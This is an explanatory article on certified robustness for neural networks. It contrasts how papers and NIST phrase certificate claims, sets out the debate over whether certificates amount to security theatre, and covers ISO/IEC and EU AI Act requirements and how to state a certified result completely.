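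The phrase "any classifier" is easy to misread too, because a network trained without noise can become almost useless once it is smoothed.

NIST's taxonomy is even less clear about later progress. Cohen's certificates already covered L2 perturbations, but the taxonomy says researchers extended certified robustness to them by combining a diffusion model with a standard classifier. The work it describes, by Carlini and colleagues, raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 71.1%. Without those numbers, readers could mistake a higher score on the same test for a new kind of protection.

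The table sets four phrases beside the results or definitions they rest on.

| Wording | Where | What it rests on | What the phrase leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "provable robustness" | NIST, March 2025 | A smoothed ImageNet classifier with 49% certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.5 | The radius and the certified accuracy |
| "guaranteed to be robust at certified points" | Mangal and colleagues, October 2023, in a figure caption | The definition of a certificate, for any Lp norm and radius | The norm, the radius and the share of points with a certificate |
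| "94% certification at small perturbations" | Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026, in the abstract | A CIFAR-10 network | The norm, the radius and whether misclassified images count |
| "deterministic certificate of safety" | Cheng and colleagues, 2026 | A limit on how many tokens an attacker changes in a prompt | The limit and the share of prompts with a certificate |

The caption by Mangal and colleagues is the most careful of the four, because it correctly limits the claim with the words "at certified points" and the paper defines the norm and radius elsewhere. But someone summarizing the caption could easily drop those words, and the sentence would then mean that the network will withstand all future attacks.

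### The charge of security theatre

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more security theatre than security, meaning that they make people feel safer without making them much safer. Names such as "certified defence" suggest an absolute improvement, but a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already altered the input. A company that takes the name literally may decide that it needs no other protection, or stop improving its model. Attackers can then use any method that the certificate doesn't cover.

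They also argue that a certificate can help an attacker directly. No adversarial example can exist within the certified radius, so an attacker who knows the radius can skip that region and search farther out. They therefore want only people with trusted access to the model to see its certificates. This advice matters most against attackers who don't have the network, since those who do can run the certifier themselves. Operators thus have a reason not to return a radius with every answer. Publishing a certified accuracy for a whole test set reveals much less, because it doesn't include a radius for the input that the attacker wants to alter.

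Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that a partial improvement is still an improvement. They agree, but they expect the word "guarantee" to create a false sense of security that outweighs the improvement. The second is that certification is still a research tool for technical users, so explaining it to everyone else can wait. They answer that technical users need to understand the limits too, and that managers without the technical background may rely on certificates too heavily.

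Cullen and colleagues compare certified robustness with differential privacy, which adds noise to statistics so that the results reveal little about any one person. Like certification, it offers a mathematical guarantee that ordinary users can't check. They repeat a warning from 2009 that such guarantees can become advertising material. They also cite user studies by Xiong and coworkers (2020) and Smart and coworkers (2022) on how expectations of privacy shape people's habits and how explaining the mechanism can make people more confident in it. Cullen and colleagues don't measure how people understand robustness certificates, and they don't describe a company that dropped other protections because of one.

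This is indirect evidence, since people may read a promise about their personal data differently from a promise about a classifier. It also suggests that longer explanations may not prevent misreadings, because people can become more confident in a mechanism without learning what it fails to cover. An explanation of a certificate therefore has to state the limits as well as the method.

### The case for a narrow guarantee

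Mangal and colleagues defend certification by arguing that a limited guarantee, such as their lower bound on accuracy under attack, is useful if it is true. They also cite studies of camera-guided machines in which a more accurate vision network allowed stronger formal safety guarantees for the whole machine. In those studies, networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were robust. A vehicle could therefore slow down whenever the network's answer fails a robustness check. However, robustness is only correlated with accuracy, and the correlation nearly vanished on the rescaled traffic signs that Franco and colleagues tested.

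Mangal and colleagues also argue that a network has to be robust if it is to rely on the right features. They imagine a network that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture, and tennis balls often appeared with dogs in the training data. Adversarial examples expose a similar fault, since a pattern that means nothing to people changes the answer. But robustness in a small ball around an input does not guarantee that the network relies on the right features. A change too small to remove the tennis ball may leave the answer at "dog", so the network could be certified robust on an image it mislabels.

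They concede that companies have not widely adopted certified defences and that the practical impact of the research is unclear. This weakens their claim that certification has practical value, but also the charge of security theatre, because a company can't be misled by a certificate it doesn't use.

Mangal and colleagues have proved that the guarantee holds under stated conditions, and Cullen and colleagues have shown that it is narrower than its name suggests. They disagree about whether certificates improve security. That depends mostly on what a company does once it has them, and neither side has evidence on this.

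A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that 5% of the attacks on a system stay inside the certified ball and that certificates stop 60% of those. Suppose also that the company's other measures, such as monitoring and human review, independently stop half of all attacks, and that every remaining attack succeeds.

| Protection | Attacks that succeed if 5% stay in the ball | Attacks that succeed if all stay in the ball |
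|---|---|---|
| Other measures only | 50% | 50% |
| Certificates only | 97% | 40% |
| Both | 48.5% | 20% |

If few attackers stay inside the ball, adding certificates helps slightly, but replacing the other measures with certificates nearly doubles the number of successful attacks. If all attackers stay inside it, certificates protect better than the other measures, and using both is much better than using either alone. The calculation leaves out the clean accuracy that a network can lose through certified training, and that loss could cancel a gain as small as 1.5 percentage points.

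A company can rely on a certificate for the attacks it covers, but it needs separate evidence about how often those attacks occur before it gives up any other protection. For phishing, the available evidence suggests that attackers rarely use them.

### What standards and laws require

The most detailed official guidance on certification is the international standard ISO/IEC *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Its second part covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a written requirement. Developers describe the system and the requirement precisely, then run a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The standard presents formal methods as a complement to other ways of assessing robustness, such as statistical analysis.

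It also states that a guarantee about one test sample does not extend to the other samples, a limit that summaries often omit. In its example, a developer takes one correctly classified picture of a car and requires the network to output "car" for every rotation of that picture within 5 degrees.

ISO/IEC also defines a stability criterion, which establishes whether a network's output stays the same as its inputs vary over a domain. A domain is the set of inputs the network might receive, described by measurable attributes. For a face detector, these might include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and the share of the face that is visible. The criterion has to hold throughout the stated domain, not only for a set of examples such as the validation data.

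Certified accuracy alone doesn't meet that requirement for a domain like this one, because it covers only small balls around the test photographs. A proof over the whole domain is more realistic when each input value has its own meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance. There, developers can define the valid values for each input and check every combination, as *Reluplex* did for the small ACAS Xu networks.

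Under the standard, anyone who states a stability criterion must define the input domain, the output values and the property they expect to hold. A fair comparison of two networks also requires the same task, domain and objective. A comparison of the two earlier MNIST results, at L-infinity radii 0.3 and 0.1, would not meet these requirements.

NIST's taxonomy gives guidance on terms, attacks and defences. It lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the three classes of defence that have proved resilient against evasion (attacks that alter a trained model's input). It also describes their drawbacks and concludes that building an accurate model that resists evasion is still an open problem.

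The same document describes real attacks that no small Lp ball would contain. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures or videos of someone else. US prosecutors said in 2022 that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

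In June 2026, NIST announced in *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for successful adversarial prompts, update the guardrails, and plan for quick recovery when an attack succeeds.

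The proof rules out reading a certificate to mean that a filter is safe against all prompts. It is consistent with certificates such as erase-and-check's, which cover a limited number of added tokens.

European law is less specific about methods. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 15* page in April 2026, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, their technical measures must address adversarial examples, tampering with training data or pre-trained components, and attacks on confidentiality.

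Article 15 does not mention certificates, norms or radii. A certificate could serve as evidence that a provider has dealt with some adversarial examples, but it would not address the other attacks the article lists. A provider who retrains the network would also need new certificates, because the duty continues after the system goes on sale.

The EU AI Act leaves measurement methods for later, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. It also aims to close the gap between the Act's legal terms and those of machine learning research, where "robustness" often means something much narrower.

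The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

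None of these texts treats an Lp certificate as sufficient evidence of robustness or security. Cullen and colleagues add that two general frameworks, the ISO/IEC 27001 security standard and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, require organisations to monitor risks continuously. But they think smaller organisations may be able to satisfy auditors simply by recording their certificates. An auditor who relies on those records needs to know exactly what each certificate covers.

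### A complete statement of one result

Cullen and colleagues want researchers to present certificates as assurances limited to a particular threat model, radius and source of data. They also want papers to report computing time, memory and how easily the computation can run in parallel. Bound propagation, for example, needs far fewer runs of the network than smoothing but may need much more memory. VNN-COMP already compares tools under controlled conditions, though Cullen and colleagues note that it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods.

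The table states one of Murray's results with the details that a reader needs to interpret it.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Certified property | The network gives the same class to every input in the ball |
| Network | Murray's fully connected ReLU network for handwritten digits |
| Norm and radius | L2, radius 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Test set | All 10,000 MNIST test images |
| Certified accuracy | 95.17% |
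| Clean accuracy, same network | 98.40% |
| Error probability | None, because the method is deterministic |
| Arithmetic | Single precision, with additions in any order and each operation rounded separately to the nearest number the format can store |
| Tool | Murray's 2026 floating-point certifier in standard mode, followed by its release number |
| Not covered | Larger changes, including most shifts and rotations; tampering with the training data; retrained or quantized versions of the network; digits from other sources |

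With both accuracy figures, a reader can work out that 3.23% of the images are classified correctly but have no certificate. Attacks on those images might or might not succeed. Given the size of the test set, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that certified accuracy on new digits from the same source should be at least about 94%.

The release number matters because tools change. Of the two versions of Marabou tested on SoundnessBench, only the older one issued false certificates. If a tool can run out of time, the statement should also give the time limit.

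NIST's sentence about "provable robustness" on ImageNet can be rewritten in the same form:

Cohen and colleagues (2019) smoothed an ImageNet classifier with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25). On 500 test images, the smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at L2 radius 0.5. The paper's own program computed the certificates from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate per attempt. The certificates assume exact arithmetic and apply to the vote over noisy copies, not to a single run of the base network. They do not cover larger changes, such as stickers and most rotations, or tampering with the training data.

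A policy paper with room for only one sentence could say that on 49% of 500 ImageNet test images, a smoothed classifier gave the correct label and would almost certainly keep it under any change of L2 length up to 0.5, a limit too small to include the change made by a sticker.
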